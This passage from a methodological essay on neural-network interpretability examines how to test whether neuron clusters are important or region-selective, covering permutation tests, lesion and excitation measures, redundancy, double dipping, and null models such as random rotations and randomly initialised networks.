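With so few draws, the test also can't identify which subclusters differ from random sets. The smallest possible p value for a single subcluster is 0.05. For 50 subclusters, the Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.05, so none would be significant unless all 50 ranked first against their random sets. With 999 draws, the smallest possible p value is 0.001, so a single subcluster could be significant on its own. *permApprox* (2026) notes that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure remains valid with discrete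 p values, though it can be too conservative.

Recent work often uses more draws. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares the effect of removing one direction from a model's activations with the effect of removing each of 500 random directions in the same layer, so the smallest possible p value is about 0.002. It then corrects for eight tests with Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false positive. For very small subclusters, one could measure every possible set, since a layer of 64 neurons has only 2,016 pairs.

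Using more random sets would make the Fisher statistic more sensitive to individual subclusters. *Standard meta-analysis methods are not robust* (2021) criticises Fisher's method because one very small p value can dominate the sum. A subcluster can contribute at most 3.69 to the sum with 19 random sets, and at most 7.60 with 999. If one of ten subclusters ranks first against its random sets and the others contribute 1 each, the p value for the network falls from 0.19 with 19 random sets to 0.03 with 999.

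Shuffling all the cluster labels would deal with the dependence. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels within each layer, keeping the number of neurons in each subcluster the same, so each shuffle still divides the whole layer into subclusters. After 999 shuffles, each subcluster has 1,000 versions, including the real one. The researcher ranks these versions, computes a Fisher statistic for each of the 1,000 clusterings, and counts how many shuffled clusterings score at least as high as the real one. If there are b of them, the p value for the network is (b + 1) / 1,000. This test doesn't assume that the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution or that the ranks are independent. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which such p values are exact.

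Researchers can also shuffle the labels of the inputs. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) does this for a language model, with inputs such as code that contains a for loop and code in which "for" appears only in a comment. This tests whether the neurons respond to the loop, but not whether their grouping matters.

Each shuffle supplies one random set for every subcluster, so 19 shuffles require no more measurements than Hod and colleagues' procedure, although the smallest possible p value for a network would be 0.05. The shuffles would also give the effect measure a proper baseline. In the earlier example, where one random set in ten was far more important than the rest, that baseline would be 0.77 instead of 1.

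## What happens when clusters are removed or strongly excited

A correlation map shows which inputs a cluster's activity follows, but not whether the network uses that activity. To find out, Hod and colleagues removed each subcluster and measured how much worse the network performed, and they searched for a single image that excites all of the subcluster's neurons. They then ranked each subcluster against random sets of neurons.

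The smallest networks were the fully connected MNIST network described earlier and a convolutional network with three layers of 64 channels, also trained on MNIST. The mid-sized network was a version of VGG, a standard image-classifier design, with 13 convolutional layers. It classified 83–87% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The largest were three published ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet18. There was only one copy of each ImageNet classifier, so those results might not hold for other copies.

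### Four measurements

To remove a subcluster, Hod and colleagues set all the weights into and out of its neurons to zero, which is called a lesion. They then test the network on images that they did not use for clustering and compute two numbers:

accuracy drop = accuracy before the lesion − accuracy after it

class range = largest drop for any class − smallest drop for any class

Suppose a network classifies ten equally common digits. If removing one subcluster lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points on every digit, the overall accuracy drop is 2 points and the class range is 0. If removing another lowers accuracy by 20 points on sevens and doesn't affect the other digits, the overall drop is again 2 points, but the class range is 20. The two subclusters are equally important to overall accuracy, but only the second is specific to a class.

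To excite a subcluster, Hod and colleagues adjust the pixels of an image in 100 small steps to increase the sum of the absolute values of the neurons' pre-ReLU activations. The final sum is the excitation score (they call it the visualisation score). A high score suggests that the neurons respond to related features, since one image can drive them all.

They also run this image through the network and compute the entropy of the output probabilities,

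H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ),

where k is the number of classes. With ten classes, H is 2.30 if they are all equally likely. It is 0.54 if one class gets 90% and the other nine share the rest equally. Low entropy means that the network assigns the image clearly to one class, which suggests that the subcluster is tied to that class. For this measure, an effect measure below 1 counts in the clusters' favour.

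The drop in accuracy measures importance, and the other three metrics measure coherence. Class range and entropy test for coherence by class, while the excitation score can detect any shared feature.

### Some clusters matter unusually much

The table gives the Fisher statistic for the accuracy drop, where about 0.98 is expected by chance. The effect measure is in brackets, where 1 means no difference.

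| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activations, whole network | Activations, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.13 (1.123) | 2.05 (1.061) | 1.46 (0.883) | 1.69 (0.929) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.29 (0.837) | 1.10 (0.814) | 1.73 (1.078) | 1.46 (0.939) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 (0.682) | 1.15 (0.808) | 1.40 (0.926) | 1.56 (0.956) |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 (1.205) | 2.15 (1.168) | 1.89 (1.129) | 1.66 (1.063) |
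| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 (0.926) | 1.29 (0.971) | 1.30 (0.979) | 1.31 (0.983) |

Nineteen of the 20 Fisher statistics are significant, all except the 1.10 for the convolutional MNIST network. But the effect measure is above 1 in only seven cases, and in five of those it is more than two standard errors above 1. Four of the five are for VGG-16.

The fully connected MNIST network with network-wide activation clusters is a typical case. Its Fisher statistic is 1.46 (p = 2 × 10⁻¹¹), which means that many more subclusters rank near the top than chance would produce. But its effect measure is 0.883, the score a subcluster would get if it did about 21% less damage than the average random set.

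Both results can be true because the subclusters divide up a fixed set of neurons. If the clustering puts all of a layer's important neurons into half of its subclusters, each of those has twice as many important neurons as the average random set. If damage is proportional to that number, each of those subclusters scores 1.33 and the others, which have no important neurons, score 0. The average is then 0.67, although half the subclusters rank at or near the top.

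Hod and colleagues conclude that clustering finds some unusually important groups of neurons, but that the groups are not always more important on average than random sets. VGG-16 is the only network whose groups are clearly more important on average with all four clustering methods. Removing one of its network-wide weight clusters does about 50% more damage, on average, than removing a random set (an effect measure of 1.205).

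Clustering by activity has no general advantage over clustering by weights in these networks. Weight-based clusters have higher Fisher statistics in VGG-16 and the fully connected network, while activation-based clusters have higher ones in the convolutional MNIST network. Hod and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because weight-based clustering uses no information about the network's behavior on real images.

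### Features rather than classes

The excitation scores show a similar pattern, with larger differences between networks.

| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activations, whole network | Activations, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.32 (1.003) | 1.21 (1.024) | 1.34 (1.020) | 1.36 (1.026) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.10 (0.998) | 1.02 (1.004) | 1.09 (0.933) | 1.05 (0.925) |
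| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.46 (0.871) | 1.00 (1.013) | 2.34 (1.327) | 2.67 (1.379) |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.72 (1.043) | 1.90 (1.076) | 1.82 (1.066) | 1.85 (1.056) |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.91 (1.061) | 2.23 (1.099) | 1.87 (1.046) | 2.01 (1.081) |

Fifteen of the 20 Fisher statistics are significant. The strongest result is for VGG on CIFAR-10 with activation clusters found layer by layer. Its effect measure of 1.379 means the best image for a typical subcluster excites it about 2.2 times as strongly as the best images for random sets excite those sets. The advantage is much smaller elsewhere, about 9–22% in the ImageNet networks and at most 5% in the fully connected MNIST network.

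None of the excitation results for the convolutional MNIST network is significant, and its activation clusters score clearly below the average random set. These results don't fit Hod and colleagues' statement that they found specialised groups in every network using both accuracy drops and excitation scores.

Only six of the 40 tests that used the two class-based measures were significant, compared with 34 of the 40 tests that used accuracy drop or excitation. Four of the six were for entropy, with Fisher statistics between 1.12 and 1.23.

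In VGG-16, the network-wide weight clusters have a Fisher statistic of 2.54 for accuracy drop but only 0.49 for class range. If about 80 subclusters had independent random ranks, the statistic would be that low less than once in a million times. Removing these subclusters therefore seems to affect the classes more evenly than removing random sets of neurons does. The count of 80 is inferred from the p value that Hod and colleagues report for the accuracy drop.

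The severity of the lesions may explain part of this. If a lesion makes the network fail on every class, the drops in accuracy differ only because the network was better at some classes to begin with. A milder lesion can ruin accuracy on some classes and spare others, which gives a larger range. Class range is therefore an unreliable measure of class coherence when some lesions are much more severe than others.

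Random lesions can also affect classes very unequally. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, removed a random half of the first convolutional layer of a small network that classifies handwritten Japanese characters. Accuracy fell by 30.9 percentage points on one class and by 0.4 on another. A large difference between classes after removing a cluster is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the effect of removing random sets of neurons.

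The weight-based clusters of VGG on CIFAR-10 are the main exception to the class results. When Hod and colleagues cluster the whole network, the Fisher statistic for class range is 2.12, but the effect measure is only 0.407. A subcluster with a larger range than all its random sets has an effect measure above 1, so at most about 40% of the subclusters can have had the largest range. The others must have had ranges far below the mean of their random sets and still ranked fairly well among them. This can happen if a few random sets do great damage and most do almost none. In that case, many of the ranks depend on tiny differences, which are weak evidence that the clusters specialise in classes.

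Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters tend to perform coherent sub-tasks, but that these sub-tasks are not specific to particular classes. Filan calls this lack of class specificity a negative result. If neurons detect high-level features that people would recognise, one would expect some of those features to matter more for some classes than for others.

The result is less of a problem for region selectivity. In halves-MNIST, a cluster the network needs to read the left digit would have a class range near zero, because the left digit alone hardly predicts the label. To detect such a cluster, one could group the test images by their left digit instead of by their label. If removing the cluster makes the network misread sevens on the left, accuracy would drop sharply for that group and only slightly for the others. Grouping the same images by their right digit should show almost no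 difference between groups. Hod and colleagues report no lesions for these networks, so the maps remain their only evidence about regions. The excitation score can't show whether a cluster is region-selective either, because it doesn't identify the feature that the neurons share.

### High excitation without a shared feature

The excitation score adds up activations without adjusting for how large each neuron's activations usually are, so a set of neurons can score well without having anything in common.

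Suppose two neurons respond to unrelated features and each can reach an activation of 10, but no image excites both. The best image for the pair scores 10. Two other neurons respond to one shared feature, but neither exceeds 2, so their best image scores only 4.

The scale of a neuron's activations can also be arbitrary. Filan points out, in discussing clusterability, that multiplying all of a ReLU neuron's inputs by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change what the network computes. Multiplying the inputs by ten would make the neuron's pre-ReLU activations ten times as large and would usually raise the excitation score of any set that contains the neuron.

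Dividing the score by the sum of the neurons' individual maximum activations would fix this. The coherent pair would get 4 / (2 + 2) = 1, and the unrelated pair would get 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. Hod and colleagues do not report a normalised score.

It is unclear how much this affects the results. Large weights make strong edges, so weight-based clustering might put neurons with large activations in the same subclusters. Spearman correlation ignores scale, so activation-based clusters are less prone to this problem. But their scores, like the halves-MNIST maps, partly measure the clustering criterion again, because neurons with strongly related activations are easier to excite together with one image.

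The score also ignores signs, so a pre-ReLU value of −10 adds as much as a value of 10, although the ReLU turns −10 into 0. This matches the clustering, which ignores signs too, but it means the image may silence some of the neurons it is meant to excite.

### Near-copies of one neuron

A cluster may consist of neurons that do almost the same thing. Both clustering methods tend to group such neurons, because they have similar activations and similar weights. Such a cluster would do well on the two measures that gave positive results, even if it did nothing that a single neuron couldn't do.

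An image that excites one copy of a neuron excites them all, so a cluster of copies can rank high on excitation. It can also rank high on accuracy drop. Suppose a layer of 64 neurons contains four copies that carry a signal the network needs. Removing the cluster removes the signal. A random set of four neurons would contain all four copies only once in 635,376 draws, so removing it would almost always leave at least one copy in place. The cluster would therefore rank first on accuracy drop.

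Hod and colleagues acknowledge the objection and give two replies. The first is that activation-based clustering should be better at finding copies, so if copies explained the results, activation clusters should do better than weight clusters. Across all the networks, they don't reliably do better. They do for excitation in VGG on CIFAR-10, where activation clusters have Fisher statistics of 2.34 and 2.67 and weight clusters have 1.46 and 1.00. Hod and colleagues trained that network with dropout, which encourages redundancy, so the strongest excitation result comes from a network in which we would expect many copies.

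Their second reply is an experiment. They trained the same VGG design without dropout or a weight penalty, which should reduce redundancy, and repeated the tests. These are the results they give for accuracy drop:

| Clusters | Fisher, regularised | Fisher, unregularised | Effect, regularised | Effect, unregularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, whole network | 1.50 | 1.27 | 0.682 | 1.033 |
| Weights, by layer | 1.15 | 0.94 | 0.808 | 0.994 |
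| Activations, whole network | 1.40 | 1.48 | 0.926 | 1.032 |
| Activations, by layer | 1.56 | 1.76 | 0.956 | 1.049 |

All four effect measures rise, but the Fisher statistic rises only for activation clusters. These clusters are the most likely to contain copies, so we would expect their statistics to fall if copies were the whole explanation. The rise supports Hod and colleagues' claim that redundancy isn't the only cause. Redundancy may still matter, because a network without dropout can contain copies, and the paper doesn't report how similar the neurons in each cluster are.

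For the unregularised networks, the published figures for excitation and entropy are the same as those for accuracy drop and class range, presumably because of a copying error. Filan's thesis repeats these figures. At least one of the two sets must be wrong, so these networks have no usable excitation results.

Even the accuracy-drop figures are somewhat uncertain. Their effect measures have standard errors of 0.003 to 0.007. For the regularised networks, the standard errors are 0.030 to 0.066 for accuracy drop and 0.004 to 0.011 for excitation, so the shared figures may be excitation results. If so, the excitation statistics for activation clusters fell from 2.34 and 2.67 with regularisation to 1.48 and 1.76 without it, as the redundancy objection predicts. The standard errors alone can't settle this, but they weaken the second reply.

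A more direct check would be to remove all but one neuron of a cluster and scale up the remaining neuron's outgoing weights to compensate. If accuracy hardly changes, the removed neurons were probably copies of the remaining one. If it falls almost as much as when the whole cluster is removed, the neurons contribute different things.

### Other numbers of clusters

VGG on CIFAR-10 is the only network that Hod and colleagues also tested with 8 and 12 clusters. The table gives its Fisher statistics for k = 8, 12 and 16, in that order.

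| Clusters | Accuracy drop | Excitation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, whole network | 1.85, 1.63, 1.50 | 1.87, 1.59, 1.46 |
| Weights, by layer | 1.03, 1.05, 1.15 | 0.83, 0.96, 1.00 |
| Activations, whole network | 1.49, 1.44, 1.40 | 2.61, 2.60, 2.34 |
| Activations, by layer | 1.77, 1.57, 1.56 | 2.72, 2.73, 2.67 |

The results for activation clusters barely depend on k. Those for network-wide weight clusters weaken as k increases but remain well above 0.98. The effect measures are less stable. For accuracy drop with activation clusters found layer by layer, the measure goes from 1.051 to 0.994 to 0.956, so even the direction of the average difference depends on k.

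This is reasonable evidence that 16 was not a lucky choice for this network. But the three values differ only by a factor of two, and Hod and colleagues did not repeat the comparison for the other designs.

### Selectivity and use

Other lesion studies suggest that a neuron's responses are a poor guide to its importance to the network. Meyes and colleagues mapped all the neurons in each of three small image classifiers, placing neurons close together if they responded similarly to about 10,000 test images. They coloured each map in three ways, by how active each neuron was for an example of a class, how selective it was for that class, and how much removing it affected accuracy on that class.

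The three colourings highlighted different groups of neurons. The neurons most selective for a class were not necessarily the most active ones for inputs of that class, and neither group matched the neurons whose removal had the largest effect. In one network, removing certain neurons improved accuracy on a class. Meyes and colleagues conclude that none of these measures is enough by itself to describe a neuron's role. However, they compared the groups by eye. For these maps they also removed only one neuron or channel at a time, so some neurons could have seemed unimportant because others duplicated their function.

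Lesions have another limitation. Removing a neuron shows how much a finished network depends on it, but the network might have learned to do equally well without such a neuron. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed class selectivity during training. They used the selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues and minimised

usual training error − α × average selectivity index,

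so that a negative α discourages class selectivity and a positive α encourages it.

In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, discouraging selectivity lowered the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. With the index at 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without any intervention. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing the index by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested, to about 25% in the most extreme case for ResNet18.

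Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the networks had simply moved their class selectivity from single neurons to groups. They had not, since the highest class selectivity of any weighted combination of neurons also fell. Image classifiers apparently don't need much class selectivity before the output layer, which fits the weak class coherence of Hod and colleagues' clusters.

These results don't extend to every kind of selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing neurons selective for edge orientation harmed accuracy more than removing less selective ones. Orientation is a feature of the image, so this selectivity is closer to the coherence that Hod and colleagues did find.

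*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) combines the tests of clusterability and specialisation into one procedure. It reports that image classifiers, including ones at ImageNet scale, are often both highly clusterable and locally specialised. It comes from largely the same researchers, so it isn't an independent replication.

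However, being clusterable doesn't seem to make a network specialised. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues found that the clusters in ordinary pretrained networks interact heavily. They also trained networks with an added penalty on interaction between clusters. These networks used smaller circuits (fewer of their parts were involved in a given computation), but their clusters were no more specialised by task.

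## Artefacts that a random-set comparison can miss

If a subcluster ranks above its random sets on some measure, it is probably not a random draw from its layer. But it can rank high without containing any region-selective neurons. The algorithm may have chosen neurons whose maps had to agree, averaging may have weakened the random sets' maps, or the random sets may be a poor match for a group of closely related neurons.

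### Agreement built in by the clustering

Activation-based clustering groups neurons because their activations correlate, and this alone makes their maps similar. Suppose neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.95, and A has a correlation of 0.5 with some pixel. To see what this implies for B, rescale all three to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and write

B = 0.95 A + E and pixel = 0.5 A + F,

where E and F are the parts that don't correlate with A. Their variances are 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975 and 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. The correlation between B and the pixel is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 plus the covariance of E and F. A covariance can't be larger in size than the square root of the product of the two variances, which here is about 0.27. B's correlation with the pixel must therefore lie between about 0.20 and 0.75.

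In general, if the neurons have a correlation of r and A has a correlation of s with the pixel, the limits for B are

rs ± √[(1 − r²)(1 − s²)].

The same limits apply to Spearman correlations, which are Pearson correlations of ranks. The table shows how the limits loosen for a pixel with s = 0.5.

| Correlation between A and B | Lowest possible for B and the pixel | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
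| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | −0.12 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.68 | 0.98 |

B's correlation is guaranteed to have the same sign as A's only if r² + s² > 1. Many pixels in a map have weak correlations, so the limits barely constrain B's correlation at any one of them.

The map as a whole is more constrained. B's map is 0.95 times A's map plus 0.31 times E's map, where E is rescaled to a variance of 1. If we treat the maps as vectors and the norm of E's map is no larger than that of A's, the cosine between the maps of A and B is at least 0.94. This bound doesn't generally hold for neurons in a random set. A cluster of closely correlated neurons should therefore have a more coherent map than most random sets, whatever its neurons respond to.

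Clustering neurons by correlated activity builds in agreement between their maps, but it doesn't force a cluster's map into one half of the image. If one neuron follows both halves equally, a neuron correlated with it will roughly do so too, and their cluster will have a clear map of the whole image. If a layer's neurons evenly covered every mixture of left and right, clustering would still group similar neurons, but many of the clusters would follow both halves. In the halves-MNIST experiment, almost all the clusters followed mainly one half, which built-in agreement can't explain.

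The limits also don't apply to weight-based clusters. Two neurons might read the same two independent, equally variable pixels, one with weights 1 and 1 and the other with weights 1 and −1. Their absolute weights are then identical, but their activations are uncorrelated. The one-sided maps that Hod and colleagues found with weight-based clusters are therefore better evidence than their activation-based maps, though neurons in a weight-based cluster can also share pixels because of how the clusters are built.

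### Why the random maps look pale

Averaging weakens maps that disagree. Take n maps, each scaled to length 1, and let c be the average cosine between two of them. The squared length of their mean is the sum of all the pairwise products, including each map with itself, divided by n². The n products of a map with itself are each 1, and the other n(n − 1) products average c, so

squared length of the mean = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)c.

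| Neurons in the set | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

Averaging the maps of 16 neurons in a cluster keeps 79% of the strength (vector length) of a single map if their average pairwise cosine is 0.6, while averaging 16 unrelated maps keeps 25%. The random set's average map will therefore look much paler, even if its neurons are as selective as those in the cluster. Its paleness shows that the neurons' maps differ, but it doesn't show that any of the neurons is unselective. The contrast also grows with the size of the set, so large clusters look more impressive next to their random sets than small ones do.

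A random map that covers both halves is similarly ambiguous. Averaging equal numbers of left-sided and right-sided neurons gives such a map at half the strength of the individual maps, while averaging neurons that all follow both halves in the same way gives one at full strength. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the average with the individual maps.

Sign alignment raises c even when the neurons are unrelated. In a large set whose maps cover every mixture of left and right evenly, with random signs, the average map has a length near zero before alignment and about 0.64 after. This makes it harder for a cluster to exceed the random sets in map strength, which is the safer direction for an error.

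But alignment can also make an average look one-sided. The table shows two ways of choosing the signs of four neurons, with each half of the image reduced to one number.

| Neuron | First choice (left, right) | Second choice (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 0, −1 |
| 4 | −0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Average | 0.25, 0.60 | 0.60, −0.25 |

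The algorithm leaves both versions unchanged, because no neuron's cosines with the others add up to less than zero. The first average mainly follows the right half and the second mainly follows the left, and the neurons' starting signs determine which one appears. A one-sided average is therefore much more convincing if the researcher also reports c and the selectivity of the individual neurons.

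### Using the same data twice

Suppose a researcher records 256 unrelated neurons on 101 images. Chance correlations between them will have a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1, and the highest among the 32,640 pairs will be about 0.4. The clustering algorithm will tend to put pairs with high correlations in the same cluster. If the researcher then draws the maps from the same images, the chance correlations will make the maps within a cluster agree. Random sets don't correct for this, because they weren't selected for being correlated in that sample.

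Neuroscientists call this circular analysis, or double dipping. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists it among the problems that undermined brain-imaging research, where it produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

The remedy is to find the clusters on one set of images and measure them, along with their random sets, on another. Splitting the neurons instead can produce a difference that doesn't confirm the clusters. Suppose a layer's left-right indices are spread evenly from −1 to 1, with no natural groups. Clustering half of the neurons might give two clusters centred on −0.5 and 0.5. If the researcher assigns each remaining neuron to the nearer centre, the held-out neurons also form two groups with averages of about −0.5 and 0.5, because the assignment separated them that way. When the images are split, each neuron keeps its cluster and gets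 a new measurement.

Hod and colleagues split their images in this way, although with 10,000 images, double dipping would have made little difference to their maps. Double dipping matters more with small datasets, such as a table of a hundred patients or a few years of monthly prices.

In a recent split-half check, reported in *FlowGenesis*, Kazanskii clustered neurons on 500 test examples and recomputed their correlations on another 500. A network trained on Fashion-MNIST had three prominent groups that still appeared in the second half. The groups in a CIFAR-10 network were smaller and less coherent, and a network trained on news articles had pronounced blocks of correlated neurons.

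With 500 examples in each half, chance correlations would be about 0.045, so strong blocks in the second half are unlikely to be noise. But the paper presents the check as a picture, without a score for how well the groups reproduce. Clustering each half separately and computing the adjusted Rand index between the two results would give such a score.

Groups of neurons can also pass a split-half check merely because their members descend from the same neuron. *FlowGenesis* networks grow by splitting neurons, and each new neuron starts with a slightly altered copy of its parent's incoming weights. The Fashion-MNIST networks ended with about 50 to 60 neurons after roughly 300 to 500 splits. Some of the groups could be families of recent copies whose weights had not yet diverged much during training, and these would stay correlated on any number of new images.

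Agreement that follows from how the algorithm defines a cluster also persists when the data are split. If two neurons really have a correlation of 0.95, their maps will agree on new images too. Splitting the data removes only the agreement that came from chance.

### Treating related neurons as unrelated

Even on new images, a cluster's neurons share their chance errors. Suppose each neuron gets a score, such as its correlation with the overall brightness of the left half, and no neuron has any real association with that brightness. If the scores have a variance of σ² and the correlation between two neurons' scores is ρ, the average score of n neurons has a variance of

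(σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For unrelated neurons, ρ is 0 and the errors largely cancel. Neurons in a cluster have similar activations, and their errors tend to be in the same direction. The next table assumes sets of 16 neurons, normally distributed scores, and unrelated neurons in the random sets.

| ρ within the cluster | Variance relative to a random set | Chance of reaching the top 5% of random sets |
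|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 1.75 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 24% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 30% |

Even a correlation of 0.05 between members of a set doubles the rate of false positives. Geneticists face the same problem when they test whether a set of genes is associated with a disease, because genes that work together tend to be active together. Instead of drawing random genes, they often shuffle the patients' diagnoses so that the correlations between genes stay intact.

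The equivalent for neurons is to shuffle which image goes with which activations, using the same shuffle for every neuron, and compare the cluster's score on the real data with its scores on the shuffled data. This can show that a cluster follows the left half at all, while random sets can show that it does so more than other neurons in its layer. With 10,000 images, almost any neuron that uses the left half will pass the shuffle test. A careful study would report both tests.

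Using more images reduces the chance errors but doesn't solve the problem of correlated neurons. For an average score, n neurons with a pairwise correlation of ρ count as about n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] uncorrelated ones, so with ρ = 0.3, a cluster of 16 counts as about three. If a neuron responds to one side of the image, a cluster of 16 near-copies of it will too. The cluster will easily beat random sets that mix neurons from both sides, even though it provides little more information than one neuron.

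A stricter comparison would use sets of neurons that are also related. For example, one could pick a neuron at random, add the 15 neurons in the layer that correlate with it most strongly, and repeat this 19 times. These sets would share most of the cluster's built-in agreement. If the clusters were no more one-sided than these sets, the clustering algorithm would have done no better than this simpler grouping, though the layer could still contain one-sided groups. Hod and colleagues did not make this comparison.

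### Untrained networks and shuffled weights

Testing whether training produced the structure requires a null model other than random sets, and the choice of null model can heavily affect the result.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the forerunner of Filan and colleagues' study of clusterability, compares trained networks with untrained ones and with shuffled copies. The researchers trained ten fully connected networks on each dataset, pruned 90% of the weights, divided each network into four clusters, and computed the n-cut, which is lower when the clusters are more cleanly divided. They made 320 shuffled copies of each network.

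| Training data | Average n-cut | Average after shuffling | Networks with a lower n-cut than all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| Random pixels, random labels | 2.09 | 2.08 | 0 of 10 |

The n-cuts of 200 untrained networks all lay between 2.3 and 2.45. Compared with these, the networks in every row of the table look clusterable, including those trained on pure noise, which had learned nothing. The noise networks' n-cut before pruning was 2.34, within the untrained range, so the change came from pruning rather than training. They are not unusually clusterable compared with their shuffled copies, which are equally sparse. Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than all of their shuffled copies.

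Shuffling only the weights that survived pruning narrows the comparison further, because it keeps the pattern of connections the same. In the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks shown in the paper, copies shuffled this way had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled ones, and the trained networks had the lowest. Both the choice of connections and the sizes of the remaining weights therefore contributed to the trained networks' low n-cuts.

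The same controls would work for correlation maps, with some care. A first-layer neuron in an untrained network has random weights on both halves of the image, so most such neurons should respond to both. Their maps would still be smooth, because neighbouring pixels correlate. If clusters from trained networks were much more one-sided than clusters from untrained networks, training would be the likely cause. Shuffling the weights is a less natural control here, because it would move some large weights to the border pixels, which are nearly always blank. The neurons would then respond more weakly, as well as to different parts of the image.

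### Changing the inputs or the axes

A researcher can test how much of a map comes from correlations between pixels by shuffling each pixel's values separately across the images. Each pixel keeps the same brightness values but no longer varies with its neighbours. A first-layer neuron's map on these inputs depends only on its weights and on how much each pixel varies, so if a broad patch disappears, it came from correlations in the images. Maps for deeper layers are harder to interpret this way, because the shuffled images look like noise and the network may respond to them quite differently than to digits.

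Rotating the axes tests whether individual neurons matter. The researcher multiplies a layer's list of pre-ReLU activations by a random rotation matrix, producing an equally long list in which each entry mixes all the original neurons. This loses no information, since the reverse rotation recovers the original activations, but the network does not apply its ReLU to the new entries.

A random rotation of the layer's activations seems a particularly good null model for region selectivity. Suppose a layer has 128 neurons that follow only the left half of the input and 128 that follow only the right, all uncorrelated and equally variable. After the rotation, almost every unit gets between 41% and 59% of its variance from each half. The layer still has exactly as much information about each half, but it no longer has one-sided units. If a real layer's clusters are one-sided and those of its rotated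 version are not, the selectivity is a property of the individual neurons and not just of the layer as a whole.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends random rotations partly because they take little compute and need no retraining. It also suggests comparisons with partly trained networks, which would show when a structure appears, and with networks in which only one block of layers has new random weights. Randomizing one block can separate what its layers add from what they receive. In a small language model, the researchers tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. The word embeddings, which are the model's input, already explained about 45% of the variation. Activations after random layers explained about 38%, and those from the trained model's final layers explained clearly more than that. Without the comparison to random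 layers, one might have attributed all of the model's geographic information to the trained layers.

A smaller change is to keep the random sets but choose their neurons to match the cluster's in activation variance. This matching matters more for excitation scores and lesions than for Spearman maps.

### When random networks score as well as trained ones

Research on sparse autoencoders shows how much these controls can matter. An autoencoder's components, called latents, are candidates for meaningful features, like clusters. Researchers often check them by having a language model describe what activates each latent, then testing whether the description predicts where the latent is active.

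Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of these models with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of the autoencoders' latents predicted activity about equally well for both, especially in the larger models. The predictions fell to roughly chance level only when they gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding. A random network apparently preserves enough of the regularities in text for the latents to be easy to describe, for example as responding to one particular word.

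Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words, and this distinguished trained models from random ones. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract features. In random models it was usually lower and did not increase with depth. So the trained models had learned something that the usual score couldn't detect. A clear map could be uninformative in the same way, and one-sidedness may be a better measure because correlated pixels don't produce it as easily.

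*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports similar results for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing in every layer of the language model BERT, but in no layer was their accuracy statistically distinguishable from that of probes trained on the same layer in 100 copies of the model with random weights. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

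Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as it was and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, the directions that represent the features stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In another, they could move, but only while their cosine with the starting direction was at least 0.8. A third fixed the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. These restricted autoencoders came close to fully trained ones:

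| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The results show that these four tests are poor at telling learned features from nearly random ones, but I wouldn't conclude that the autoencoders had learned nothing. In the second version, a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction, while two random directions in the main model tested typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The other versions could also train the parts that weren't fixed.

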